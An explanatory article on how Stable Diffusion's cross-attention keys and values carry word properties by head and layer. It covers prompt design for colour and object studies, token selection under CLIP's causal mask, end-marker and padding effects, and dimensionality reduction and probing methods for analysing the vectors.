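# Interpreting cross-attention keys and values by head and layer in text-to-image models

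## How words reach the image through keys, values, heads and layers

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate a picture from a written prompt. Most published work on how they use the prompt's words concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models that first appeared in 2022. These models combine words and image in one operation, cross-attention, which turns each word into two kinds of vector, a key and a value. The key helps determine where the word affects the image, and the value determines what the word adds there. The network does this in more than a hundred parallel units called attention heads, which are spread over many layers and each compute their own keys and values. Interpreting the keys and values means finding out which properties of a word they carry, such as whether it names a vehicle or a colour, and in which heads and layers.

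*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to an image, and the diffusion model learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 30 to 50 steps. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and can restore it, and ran the denoising in the compressed "latent" space. The *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (Rombach, 2022) gives a downsampling factor of 8, so a 512-by-512 colour image becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks this grid in stages and then enlarges it again.

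A separate text encoder processes the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and its weights stay fixed during U-Net training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the encoder at about 123 million parameters and the U-Net at about 860 million. The encoder's output has 77 slots, whatever the length of the prompt. For "a red car", the slots correspond to a start marker, the three words, an end marker and 72 copies of the end marker as padding. Each slot holds a text embedding of 768 numbers.

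*Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) points out that other words in the prompt have already influenced these embeddings by the time they reach cross-attention. The vector for "car" therefore differs between "a red car" and "a blue car", which makes it harder to tell which word a colour came from.

### One cross-attention step

Write c for the 77-by-768 matrix of text embeddings, and z for the image features at some layer of the U-Net, with one row for each position in the grid. A head has three learned matrices that produce its queries, keys and values:

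Q = zW_Q,  K = cW_K,  V = cW_V

It then compares every query with every key and turns the scores into weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the head width, the number of entries in each query and key. The scaled scores inside the brackets are the attention logits. Softmax makes them positive and makes each row sum to one, so every image position divides a fixed budget of attention among the 77 tokens. One column of A, laid out as a grid, is the attention map of one token. Finally the head mixes the values by these weights, and an output matrix carries the mixture back into the image features:

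Δz = A V W_O

The formula for a whole layer places the outputs of its heads side by side and multiplies the resulting row by a single matrix W_O. This product equals a sum in which each head's output is multiplied by its own block of rows in W_O, so one can study each head's contribution separately.

For the prompt "a red car", one head's query at an image position where the body of the car is forming might yield logits of 2 for the start marker, 0 for "a", 1 for "red", 3 for "car" and 0 for the end marker. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the padding tokens. Softmax raises e to each logit and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.23, 0.03, 0.08, 0.62 and 0.03. The head's output at this position is then 62% of the value of "car", 23% of the value of the start marker, and small amounts of the rest. At a position in the sky, the five keys are the same but the query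 is different. If the logits there are 3 for the start marker and 0 for everything else, the start marker gets 83% of the weight and "car" only 4%. The value of "car" is the same vector at both positions, but it contributes much less to the head's output in the sky.

The attention weights can't show whether this head contributes to redness. Although "red" received a weight of only 0.08, the embedding of "car" already contains some information from "red", and the head may be writing colour from there.

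### Where a token acts and what it writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced a way of splitting an attention head in language models that applies here almost unchanged. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, carried it over to Stable Diffusion. For image position i and token j, the logit is

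z_i W_Q W_Kᵀ c_jᵀ / √d

and what the head adds at position i is

Σ_j A_ij · c_j W_V W_O

The query and key matrices appear only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit, which determines where a token acts. The value and output matrices appear only as W_V W_O, the OV circuit, which determines what the token adds to the output once it receives attention weight. The products are more meaningful than their factors because multiplying W_K by any invertible matrix, with a compensating change in W_Q, moves all the keys but leaves every logit, and so every image, unchanged.

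In a head of width 40, each product also has a rank of at most 40. The head can therefore use at most 40 independent directions of the 768-dimensional text embedding to place a word in the image, and at most 40 to write its content.

Within one head at one step, changing W_V would leave the attention map unchanged, so Bae and colleagues are right to describe the QK computation there as entirely independent of the content that the head transmits. But keys and values are both computed from the same text embedding, so a key may carry information about colour just as a value may, even if the network uses it only for placement. Each layer's output also changes the image features, which changes the queries in the next layer and at the next step. Placement and content are therefore much less separate over a whole generation.

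### The layout of Stable Diffusion

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, count 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.x. The configuration files support this count, but one entry has a misleading name. In the U-Net file that the model-hosting company Hugging Face distributes, "attention_head_dim: 8" gives the number of heads in a layer, although it looks like the width of each head. The original configuration, a copy of which Hugging Face also hosts, labels this number more clearly as "num_heads: 8". It also lists a text width of 768 and a base of 320 channels, which the network multiplies by 1, 2, 4 and 4 as the grid shrinks. The eight heads share a layer's channels equally, so each head is 40, 80 or 160 channels wide, depending on the layer.

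Three blocks on the way down contain two cross-attention layers each, three on the way up contain three each, and the middle block contains one, for a total of 16 layers and 128 heads. Ferrotorch, a software project that repackages the version 1.5 network, explicitly names the middle block in its description of the network.

Stable Diffusion 2.x has the same 16 layers but splits them into heads differently. Its configuration file, also on Hugging Face, sets the head width at 64, so the number of heads varies between layers. The text embeddings are also longer, at 1,024 numbers each. The table shows both versions for a 512-pixel image.

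| Image grid | Channels | Cross-attention layers | Heads per layer in 1.x (width) | Heads per layer in 2.x (width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 320 | 2 down, 3 up | 8 (40) | 5 (64) |
| 32 × 32 | 640 | 2 down, 3 up | 8 (80) | 10 (64) |
| 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 2 down, 3 up | 8 (160) | 20 (64) |
| 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 1 middle | 8 (160) | 20 (64) |
| Total | | 16 | 128 | 195 |

The total of 195 agrees with the figure that Bae and colleagues report for version 2.1.

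Stable Diffusion XL is a much larger network. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, removed attention from the finest grid and stacked up to ten transformer blocks, each with its own cross-attention layer, where earlier versions had one. They also joined the outputs of two text encoders into embeddings of 2,048 numbers. With heads of width 64, the network has 10 layers of 10 heads and 60 layers of 20 heads, for a total of 1,300, the number Park and colleagues give. "Head 5 in layer 7" is therefore a different component in each of the three versions, and a finding about it in one version does not directly apply to the others.

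### Why keys and values need no image

The formulas for K and V contain only the text embeddings and fixed weights. The text encoder runs once, before denoising begins, and receives neither the image nor the step number. So in these U-Nets, a prompt's keys and values are the same at every step and for every random seed. The queries come from the image features, which change at every step.

This makes the keys and values easy to study. Getting all of them for "a red car" in Stable Diffusion 1.x takes one run of the text encoder, whose output is then multiplied by 32 matrices, two for each layer. This yields about 1.9 million numbers, which take up less than 8 megabytes at ordinary precision, without generating an image. An investigator can do this for thousands of prompts in the time it takes to generate a handful of pictures. In normal use, the model also runs a second pass at each step with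 an empty prompt and pushes the image away from that result to strengthen the effect of the words. The empty prompt has its own keys and values, which are also fixed.

The effect of a fixed key still varies because it depends on the queries. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) recorded attention maps over 30 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that they were broad and shifting early on, then more settled. Because the keys stayed constant, these changes must have come from the queries. Studying keys alone can therefore show which distinctions a head can make among words, but not where in a given image the head will use them. Treating keys as fixed also does not work for newer diffusion transformers, which process text and image tokens in one joint sequence, so the text vectors change as the image does.

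### What averaged attention maps leave out

Researchers began interpreting Stable Diffusion by studying its cross-attention maps. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of an image each word influences most. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), takes a word's attention maps from every head, layer and denoising step, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them into a single heat map. Keeping only the pixels above some fraction of the maximum value, such as 0.4, gives a sharp outline.

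They tested DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0 by outlining objects in generated images by hand and measuring the overlap, which is the area that map and outline share divided by the area that either covers. On realistic prompts and 80 common object classes, DAAM reached 64.8%. Marking the whole image as the object gives 20.4%, and Mask2Former, a segmentation network that had learned those classes from labelled examples, reached 84.0%. That is a good result for a method with no training of its own, and researchers still use DAAM, including Xiao and Legrady, who built their recordings on it.

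In the same paper, Tang and colleagues found that descriptive adjectives attend far beyond the nouns they modify, and that changing only the adjective changes the whole image, even with the layout of the scene held fixed. The maps cannot explain this. A heat map for "red" can show that the word reaches the road and the sky, but not whether it adds redness there, a general mood, or almost nothing because the value is small. That depends on the OV circuit, which DAAM leaves out.

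Adding up all heads also hides differences between them. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) repeated the DAAM procedure on 100 animal pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using only 30 heads. They chose the heads that ranked highest for animals by head relevance vectors, which score how often each head matches a concept best. Overlap with automatically generated outlines rose from 0.754 to 0.777 at the best threshold. The gain is small, and at that threshold it disappeared with 20 or 40 heads. The 30 lowest-ranked heads scored 0.617, which is better evidence that heads differ.

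In their most telling case, a single image generated from a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk showed both an animal and a computer mouse. The DAAM map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the heads that ranked highest for electronics covered only the device.

Intervention experiments also suggest that heads differ in how they affect the image. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, studied prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce pictures from its training data. In each of the first four cross-attention layers, they picked the three heads whose attention maps differed most between the real prompt and the empty one. Turning these heads down made the output much less like the training picture, while turning down the three heads with the smallest difference had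 almost no effect, a contrast that averaging over all 128 heads would have hidden.

Even a single head's attention map shows only where a word acts. Two heads could have identical maps for "car" while one writes the shape of a vehicle and the other writes its colour. Bae and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly analysed attention maps and left the translation from text to visual features largely unexamined. They rank heads without using maps, by measuring how much a phrase such as "in Van Gogh style" changes what each head's OV circuit produces from the text embedding.

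## Choosing the words, prompts and tokens to record

To find out whether a head's keys or values encode colour, an investigator needs many of them, each labelled with the colour and object in its prompt. Collecting them from Stable Diffusion takes six steps:

1. Choose the concepts to compare. Park and colleagues' word list for head relevance vectors covers 34, but colours and objects are enough to show the method.
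2. Choose words for each concept. Ten colours could be red, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black, white and grey. Ten objects could be a car, chair, cup, hat, bag, ball, bowl, vase, sofa and bicycle.
3. Choose one or more templates, such as "a {colour} {object}", and fill them in.
4. Run the text encoder on every prompt and keep its 77 text embeddings.
5. Multiply the embeddings of the chosen tokens by each head's W_K and W_V.
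6. Store every vector with its layer, head, colour, object, template, token position and the number of tokens in the prompt.

Step 4 must use the embeddings that the U-Net receives, after the encoder's final normalisation. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from the encoder's intermediate layers and found this normalisation crucial to making them coherent.

Pairing ten colours with ten objects gives 100 prompts. Recording one token from each prompt gives 100 keys and 100 values in each of the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.x, or 12,800 of each, which take up about 10 megabytes. Keeping the keys and values of all 77 tokens would take about 770 megabytes. The text embeddings they are computed from take up only 24 megabytes, so it is easier to save the embeddings and recompute the keys and values when needed.

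### Crossing colours with objects

The simplest data set consists of single-word prompts, such as "red", "blue", "car" and "chair". It can show whether a head separates colour words from object words, although a gap between the two groups may only reflect the difference between adjectives and nouns. Because no prompt combines a colour with an object, the data can't show whether the head encodes that a car is red.

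A different problem with everyday phrases such as "red apple", "yellow banana" and "green frog" is that each colour appears with only one object. Suppose one coordinate of a head's key is 5 for "red car" and −1 for "green apple". The difference of 6 could come from the colour, the object or both. Recording the two missing combinations separates these effects. If "green car" gives 3 and "red apple" gives 1, changing the colour shifts the coordinate by 2 and changing the object shifts it by 4.

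A crossed design, which pairs every colour with every object, does the same for whole vectors. One can write the key or value for colour i and object j as

x_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij

where m is the average over all prompts, a_i is the shift that comes with the colour, b_j is the shift that comes with the object, and g_ij is whatever is specific to the combination. Each kind of shift averages to zero by definition. Averaging the ten prompts that contain "red" therefore cancels the object shifts and leaves m plus the shift for red. In a list where every colour has its own object, a_i and b_j always occur together, and no later analysis can pull them apart.

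The combination term matters in practice. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) crossed 60 objects with 16 colours and materials to make 960 prompts. In a related test with seven colours, they compared the embedding of each object word with and without a colour in front of it. The embedding of "chair" changed by similar amounts for all the colours, but "sheep" changed very differently with "black" than with "white", and "blue apple" stood out from "apple" with other colours. Averaging over objects would hide these differences, so individual combinations are worth examining too.

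A second template, such as "a photo of a {colour} {object}", doubles the set to 200 prompts and shows which patterns depend on the wording. Running the same prompts again would add no new information.

Studying which colour belongs to which object requires prompts with two colours and two objects. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, built 100 pairs of such prompts by swapping the attributes, as in "yellow grass and silver fence" and "silver grass and yellow fence". Both versions contain the same words, so any difference between them must come from word order. In their test, CLIP matched a real photograph to the correct sentence 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A head may therefore receive little information about word order.

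### Which token contains the colour

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. In "a red car", the embedding of "car" can therefore contain information from "red", but not the reverse. The encoder has no padding mask, so the padding tokens after the prompt can also contain the prompt's content.

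This greatly affects the 100 prompts, as the table shows for the template "a {colour} {object}" with one-token words.

| Token recorded | Text that can influence it | Different vectors in 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | None of the prompt | 1 |
| "a" | "a" | 1 |
| Colour word | "a" and the colour | 10 |
| Object word | The whole phrase | 100 |
| End marker or any one padding position | The whole phrase | 100 |

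Recording the colour word gives ten distinct vectors, each repeated ten times. In a plot, the points for each colour are identical, and a classifier trained on some of the prompts will label the rest without error because the same vectors were in its training data. Neither result gives any information about coloured objects. In "a car that is red", the word order is reversed, so the vector for "red" can contain information about the car. Recording both word orders helps to separate meaning from position.

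There is some evidence that the object word passes on its colour. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhuang and colleagues took the embeddings for prompts such as "green car" and replaced some of them with embeddings from the same prompt without the colour. The green disappeared from the picture when they replaced the object word, the end marker and the padding, even though the embedding of "green" was still there, but it was visible when they replaced only the end marker and padding. The same happened with "red cat", but for less natural combinations such as "blue apple", the colour was lost either way. These are single examples, but they suggest that the object word is a better place to look for an object's colour than the colour word.

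*TIE* (2026) locates this mixing more precisely by blocking other tokens from drawing on an attribute word, one encoder layer at a time. Blocking in the first layer often weakened or removed the attribute in the image, while blocking in later layers had much less effect. *TIE* also found that the final embeddings alone give no clear measure of how strongly an attribute and an object belong together. A high similarity between the embeddings of "red" and "car" is therefore weak evidence that the model will draw a red car.

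Diffusion transformers often use T5, an encoder that reads in both directions, so the counts in the table don't apply to them.

### The end marker and the padding

CLIP's training compares only the output at the end marker with the image, so this embedding summarizes the whole prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much Stable Diffusion 1.5 relies on it. They formed 3,000 pairs of prompts, 2,000 from the template "a {attribute} {noun}" and 1,000 from longer sentences. For each pair, they combined the words of one prompt with the end tokens of the other and checked which prompt the generated image matched better.

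The end tokens influenced the images more than the words did. On BLIP-VQA, which scores an image by having a model answer questions such as "a blue bird?" about it, the images averaged 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the end tokens and 0.33 for the prompt that supplied the words. Two other measures also showed that the end tokens had more influence. In one example, combining the words "a brown chair" with the end tokens of "a blue bird" produced a bird with some brown in it. Yi and colleagues suggest that the end tokens determine the object's shape early on, while the words can still add colour to it.

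They also swapped the keys and values separately. When they swapped only the end tokens' keys, the images stayed close to the original words, scoring 0.71 for the words and 0.24 for the end tokens. When they swapped only the values, the scores were 0.37 and 0.40, so most of the effect came from the values. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the start marker, which received over 90% of the attention on average, so swapping the end tokens' keys could redistribute little of it.

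"End tokens" in these experiments means the end marker and all the padding after it, which fill most of the slots in a short prompt. Their influence could come from their content or their number. To test this, Yi and colleagues repeated the prompt's words to leave fewer slots for end tokens, and the images then followed the words more closely. But the repetition also added copies of the words, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. In another test, they replaced the word embeddings with zeros, and the BLIP-VQA score fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Replacing the end tokens instead lowered it to 0.54, so the words matter, but less than the end tokens.

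Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested the end marker and the padding separately. They used 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image, set the embeddings of the end marker, the words or the padding to zero, and measured how similar the new picture was to the original. The similarity was 0.95 without the end marker, 0.42 without the words and 0.07 without the padding. Removing the end marker had little effect because the padding still held dozens of similar embeddings.

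Memorised prompts are unusual, though. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, zeroing 70% of the padding reduced the average CLIPScore, which measures how well text and image match by comparing their CLIP embeddings, only from 0.35 to 0.34. In version 1.4, the padding may strongly influence which particular picture appears without being the only source of the prompt's content.

*Padding Tone* (2025) came to a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion 2 and XL. Replacing the padding with padding from an empty prompt did not change how well the images matched the text. Keeping only the end marker gave a CLIPScore of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 in XL, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompt. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of XL, where the end marker alone produced a matching image for 62% of prompts and the full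 prompt for 73%.

Kim and No present their findings as contradicting *Padding Tone*, but the two studies tested different models. Both can be right, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a separate padding token, while 1.4 pads by repeating the end marker. Findings about padding in 1.4 should not be assumed to hold for 2.1.

Even in version 1.4, the padding tokens differ from one another. Zhuang and colleagues compared the end marker with the last padding token in 19,648 prompts and most often found cosine similarities of about 0.66 to 0.71 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). *STEDiff* (2026) reports that this similarity falls faster along the padding when the prompt is complex. Colour information also weakens along the padding. In Zhuang and colleagues' examples, green and red appeared properly when the end marker and the first 23 padding tokens came from the coloured prompt. In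 two other arrangements, the green was pale and the red was missing.

It makes sense to record the object word, the end marker and a few padding positions as separate data sets. Averaging all 77 tokens of "a red car" gives "car" a weight of 1.3%, while the end marker and padding make up 95%, so the average could hide a head's strong response to "car". Each extra word in a prompt also replaces one padding token, which changes the average and can produce clusters that reflect prompt length.

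### Words and positions that distort the comparison

CLIP's tokenizer splits many words and names into several tokens, so it matters which one is recorded. Kaplan and colleagues generated images from one token at a time in SDXL-Turbo. When a single token was enough to produce the item, it was usually the last one, such as "Square" in "Times Square". For 55% of items, no single token was enough. However, the test also replaced the end marker with one from an empty prompt, so it may understate what the word tokens contribute in normal use.

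The last token is the sensible choice because only its embedding can encode the whole word. Taking the first token instead is a mistake that is easy to spot in the data. The token "fire" has exactly the same embedding in "a red fire engine" and "a red fire hydrant", so the two objects have identical keys and values in every head.

Long colour names also change the position of the words after them. "Cornflower-blue" takes up several tokens where "red" takes one, so "car" comes later in "a cornflower-blue car" than in "a red car". CLIP adds position information to every token, so the keys of "car" may differ between the two prompts for reasons unrelated to colour. The same problem affects comparisons between "a car" and "a red car". Colouring the points in a plot by token count or template will reveal the resulting clusters. Using only words that the tokenizer keeps whole avoids most of this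 problem, as long as every template also appears with every colour and object.

The order of two objects in a prompt also matters. In "a red car and a blue cup", the embedding of "car" can contain information about only one colour, red, but the embedding of "cup" can contain information about both colours and the car. Toker and colleagues found that the first noun usually became recognisable at an earlier layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder than the second, regardless of which was grammatically more important. If cars always come first and cups second, a difference between them may just be due to position, so each object should appear equally often in both places.

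Some words have more than one meaning. In a note comparing CLIP with T5, Ethan Smith gives the example of "A bat flew through the air", where CLIP's embedding of "bat" can't draw on the later word "flew" and so stays ambiguous between the animal and the sports equipment. "Orange" causes more trouble in a study of colour. Its embedding in "an orange car" is identical to the one in "an orange", where it means the fruit, so on a plot of word keys it may lie closer to "apple" than to "red". Writing "an orange coloured car" makes the meaning clearer in the embeddings of "car" and the end marker but doesn't change the embedding of "orange", which is why the list of ten colours above leaves it out. "Orange" is also the only basic colour that needs "an", which would change the context for the words after it. "Gold" is risky too, because in one of Zhuang and colleagues' examples the model seemed to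 treat the gold in a gold strawberry as a separate object.

Rare words may also form a group of their own. Toker and colleagues studied DeepFloyd, an image generator that uses T5. They found that common animals such as the kangaroo were recognisable as early as layer 8 of 24, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. If the rare animals, tools and vehicles in a data set lie together, the head may be separating words by how familiar they are. Choosing words of similar frequency within each category reduces this risk.

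### Colours that the model can draw

A model may draw the wrong picture for a correctly labelled prompt. In *Color Bind*, Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They tested each of the 140 named web colours in prompts such as "a teal colored hat", with five objects and ten random seeds, and kept the 35 colours that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 rendered consistently. They also left out objects with a typical colour, such as bananas, and objects with little visible surface, such as glasses.

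To score an image, they isolated the object and compared its colours with the one in the prompt. A colour counted as correct if it was less than 10 units from the prompt's colour in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match visible differences. The table gives the share of correct colours for prompts with one coloured object and with two.

| Model | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, very different colours |
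|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| FLUX-dev, a diffusion transformer | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Many of the errors with two objects were colours on the wrong object. When Shomer Chai and colleagues accepted either of the prompt's two colours for each object, Stable Diffusion 2.1's score on very different colours rose from 0.26 to 0.50.

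These results favour starting with one object per prompt when recording keys and values. Relating the vectors to colours in the image also requires measuring those colours, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 missed the requested shade about half the time even with one object. Screening the colours first, as *Color Bind* does, removes colour words that the model can barely render, but it also limits any conclusion about the heads to colours that the model already draws fairly well.

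## Reducing keys and values to a few dimensions

In a head of width 40, the keys for the 100 prompts that pair ten colours with ten objects form a table of 4,000 numbers, and it is hard to tell from the table whether the red objects have similar keys. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the keys vary most. Plotting the keys along the top two directions keeps as much of the variation as any two-dimensional linear projection can. The procedure is the same for values.

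### PCA on one head

1. Stack the object word's keys into a matrix X with 100 rows and 40 columns.
2. Subtract the average key from every row. Without this step, the top direction may mostly point from zero towards the average, which says nothing about how the prompts differ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix S = XᵀX / 100, which has 40 rows and 40 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together.
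4. Find the unit vectors u for which Su = λu. These are the components, and λ is the variance along each one. Sort them from the largest λ to the smallest.
5. Divide each λ by the sum of them all to get the share of variance that the component explains.
6. Multiply X by the top two components, which gives two coordinates for each prompt, and plot them.
7. Colour the points by label, once for the colour in the prompt and once for the object.

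PCA never uses the labels, so if the red objects lie together in the plot, the labels did not put them there.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a head's keys had only two numbers each:

- red car (3, 1)
- red cup (3, −1)
- blue car (−3, 1)
- blue cup (−3, −1)

The average is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The horizontal coordinate is always 3 or −3, which gives a variance of 9, and the vertical coordinate is always 1 or −1, which gives a variance of 1. The products of the two coordinates are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which add up to zero, so the covariance is zero and the components are the two axes. The horizontal component explains 90% of the variance. Position along it depends only on whether the prompt contains "red" or "blue", so it can reasonably be called the colour component. The vertical component explains the other 10% and depends only on the object. Rescaling the head's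 key axes would change these percentages, even if a matching change to the queries left every image the same.

An attribute can be readable from a head's keys without appearing in a plot of their top two principal components. For example, a head's keys might have three coordinates. The first two place four objects at the corners (±3, ±2) of a rectangle, and the third is 1 for red and −1 for blue, with each object appearing once in each colour. The variances are 9, 4 and 1, so the top two components explain 93% of the total. In a plot of those two, every red object lies exactly on top of its blue counterpart, although the sign of the third coordinate always gives the colour.

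The problem grows with the number of colours. The shifts for ten colours sum to zero, so they can span up to nine dimensions. If the colours were equally far apart, the best two-dimensional projection would show only two ninths (22%) of the variance between them. A PCA plot without ten visible groups is therefore weak evidence that a head ignores colour.

### What t-SNE and UMAP add

The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP can often show ten such groups in two dimensions because they are nonlinear. They are designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours and give much less weight to all other distances.

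t-SNE starts by converting the distances between keys into probabilities. For keys x_i and x_j, the probability is proportional to

exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

where σ_i sets how far the neighbourhood of key i reaches. The program chooses σ_i separately for each key, so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. It averages the probabilities for i and j into a single number p_ij and places the points on the page. From their distances there it computes a second set of probabilities q_ij, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points step by step to reduce the sum of p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). UMAP instead links each key to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes others apart.

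This procedure makes distances between clusters in the plots unreliable. For two keys in distant groups, p_ij is almost zero, so the sum barely changes whether the groups end up moderately or very far apart. A red cluster that lies closer to pink than to green is therefore not evidence that the head treats red and pink as similar. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because σ_i shrinks in crowded regions and grows in sparse ones, which makes tight and loose groups look about equally large. The layout can also depend on the random seed, so an investigator should run several seeds and trust only the groupings that recur.

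Common software defaults to a perplexity of 30 for t-SNE and 15 neighbours for UMAP. Both are too high for the 100 prompts, where each key has only nine others of its own colour. Values of 5 to 8 make more sense, but low settings can produce small clumps from noise, so it helps to run the same method on random vectors for comparison.

Reporting a number with the plot can prevent some misreadings. *MultiCompose* (2026) uses t-SNE to show where personalised tokens, such as one for a particular dog, lie in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion XL, and also ranks them among 73 embeddings. One method's token drifted to rank 72, while MultiCompose's token stayed near the centre at rank 33. Such a rank is informative if it is computed from the full vectors rather than from positions in the plot.

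### Turning pictures into measurements

Comparing 128 plots by eye is unreliable, so each head also needs numbers. Variance partitioning splits the variation of the keys x_ij around their average m into the colour shifts a_i, object shifts b_j and combination terms g_ij of the crossed design. For ten colours and ten objects,

Σ‖x_ij − m‖² = 10 Σ‖a_i‖² + 10 Σ‖b_j‖² + Σ‖g_ij‖²

because the shifts average to zero and the cross terms cancel. Dividing each term on the right by the total gives the shares for colour, object and interaction. The calculation uses every dimension, so it also counts colour differences that a two-component plot would miss.

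In the four-point example, the shift for red is (3, 0), the shift for "car" is (0, 1), and they add up exactly to the red car's key. Colour therefore gets 90%, object 10% and interaction 0%. Suppose a third coordinate is 1 for the red car and the blue cup, and −1 for the other two. It shows whether a pair is one of those two combinations, but doesn't reveal the colour or the object alone. The shares become 82% for colour, 9% for object and 9% for interaction.

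Even meaningless labels explain some variance, so the shares should be compared with a chance level. Shuffling the ten colour labels within each object and recalculating the shares gives this level. On average, shuffled colours explain a tenth of the variance that object does not explain. If object explains 80% of the variance, the chance level for colour is 2%, so a colour share of 6% would be well above chance.

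Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, applied variance partitioning to prompts about two shapes, such as a red square above a blue circle. For each factor, they calculated the variance it explains by itself and the variance that no other factor explains. These measures agree in a fully crossed design but differ when factors overlap, as they do here because the two shapes are never the same. In one text encoder, the second shape explained 51% of the variance by itself and 38% uniquely. Wang and colleagues also warn that making the shifts sum to zero can distort them. With only two colours, this constraint makes the shift for red the exact opposite of the shift for blue, regardless of what the head does.

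A linear probe instead tests whether a simple rule can identify the colour from a key, even if the keys for different colours differ only slightly. For ten colours, the probe calculates ten scores of the form k·w + b, where k is the key and each score has its own weights w, and chooses the colour with the highest score. The investigator trains the probe on the keys for eight objects, tests it on the other two, and repeats this with a different pair held out each time until every object has been tested. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

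Cluster scores measure whether the points of each group lie close together. The silhouette, for instance, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its own group and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1. The three measurements give very different impressions of the object when applied to the four points.

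| Label | Share of variance | Probe accuracy | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Object | 10% | 100% | −0.31 |

A colour probe trained on the cars correctly identifies the colours of the cups, and an object probe trained on the red objects correctly identifies the blue ones. The silhouette score for object is still negative, because a red car is much closer to a red cup than to a blue car. Strong grouping by colour lowers the object score when prompts cross colour with object, so silhouette scores suit prompts that differ in a single respect, such as plain nouns from several categories. Variance shares measure how much a head's keys change with colour, and probes show whether colour can be decoded from the keys.

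### Probes that memorise words

A probe can succeed by recognising words rather than the property they share. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb from the word itself, without using its role in the sentence. The same can happen with object categories. If "car" appears in ten colours and a random split puts eight of its keys in the training set, the probe only has to recognise "car" to label the other two as vehicles. To test the category, all ten keys must be held out together. The list of ten objects contains only two vehicles, so holding out one leaves a single vehicle for training, and a study of categories needs more words per category.

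Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model, then retrained them with a random label for every word. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much less informative. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

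Selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read. If one head leads another by half a point in a colour or category test, that lead could also come from word identity being easier to read in that head.

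However, low selectivity can be caused by the vectors rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the random-label task on a language model with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially. A probe will also do well on random labels if a head's keys clearly distinguish every word. Testing on new words avoids much of this problem, because memorised random labels don't help with words the probe has never seen.

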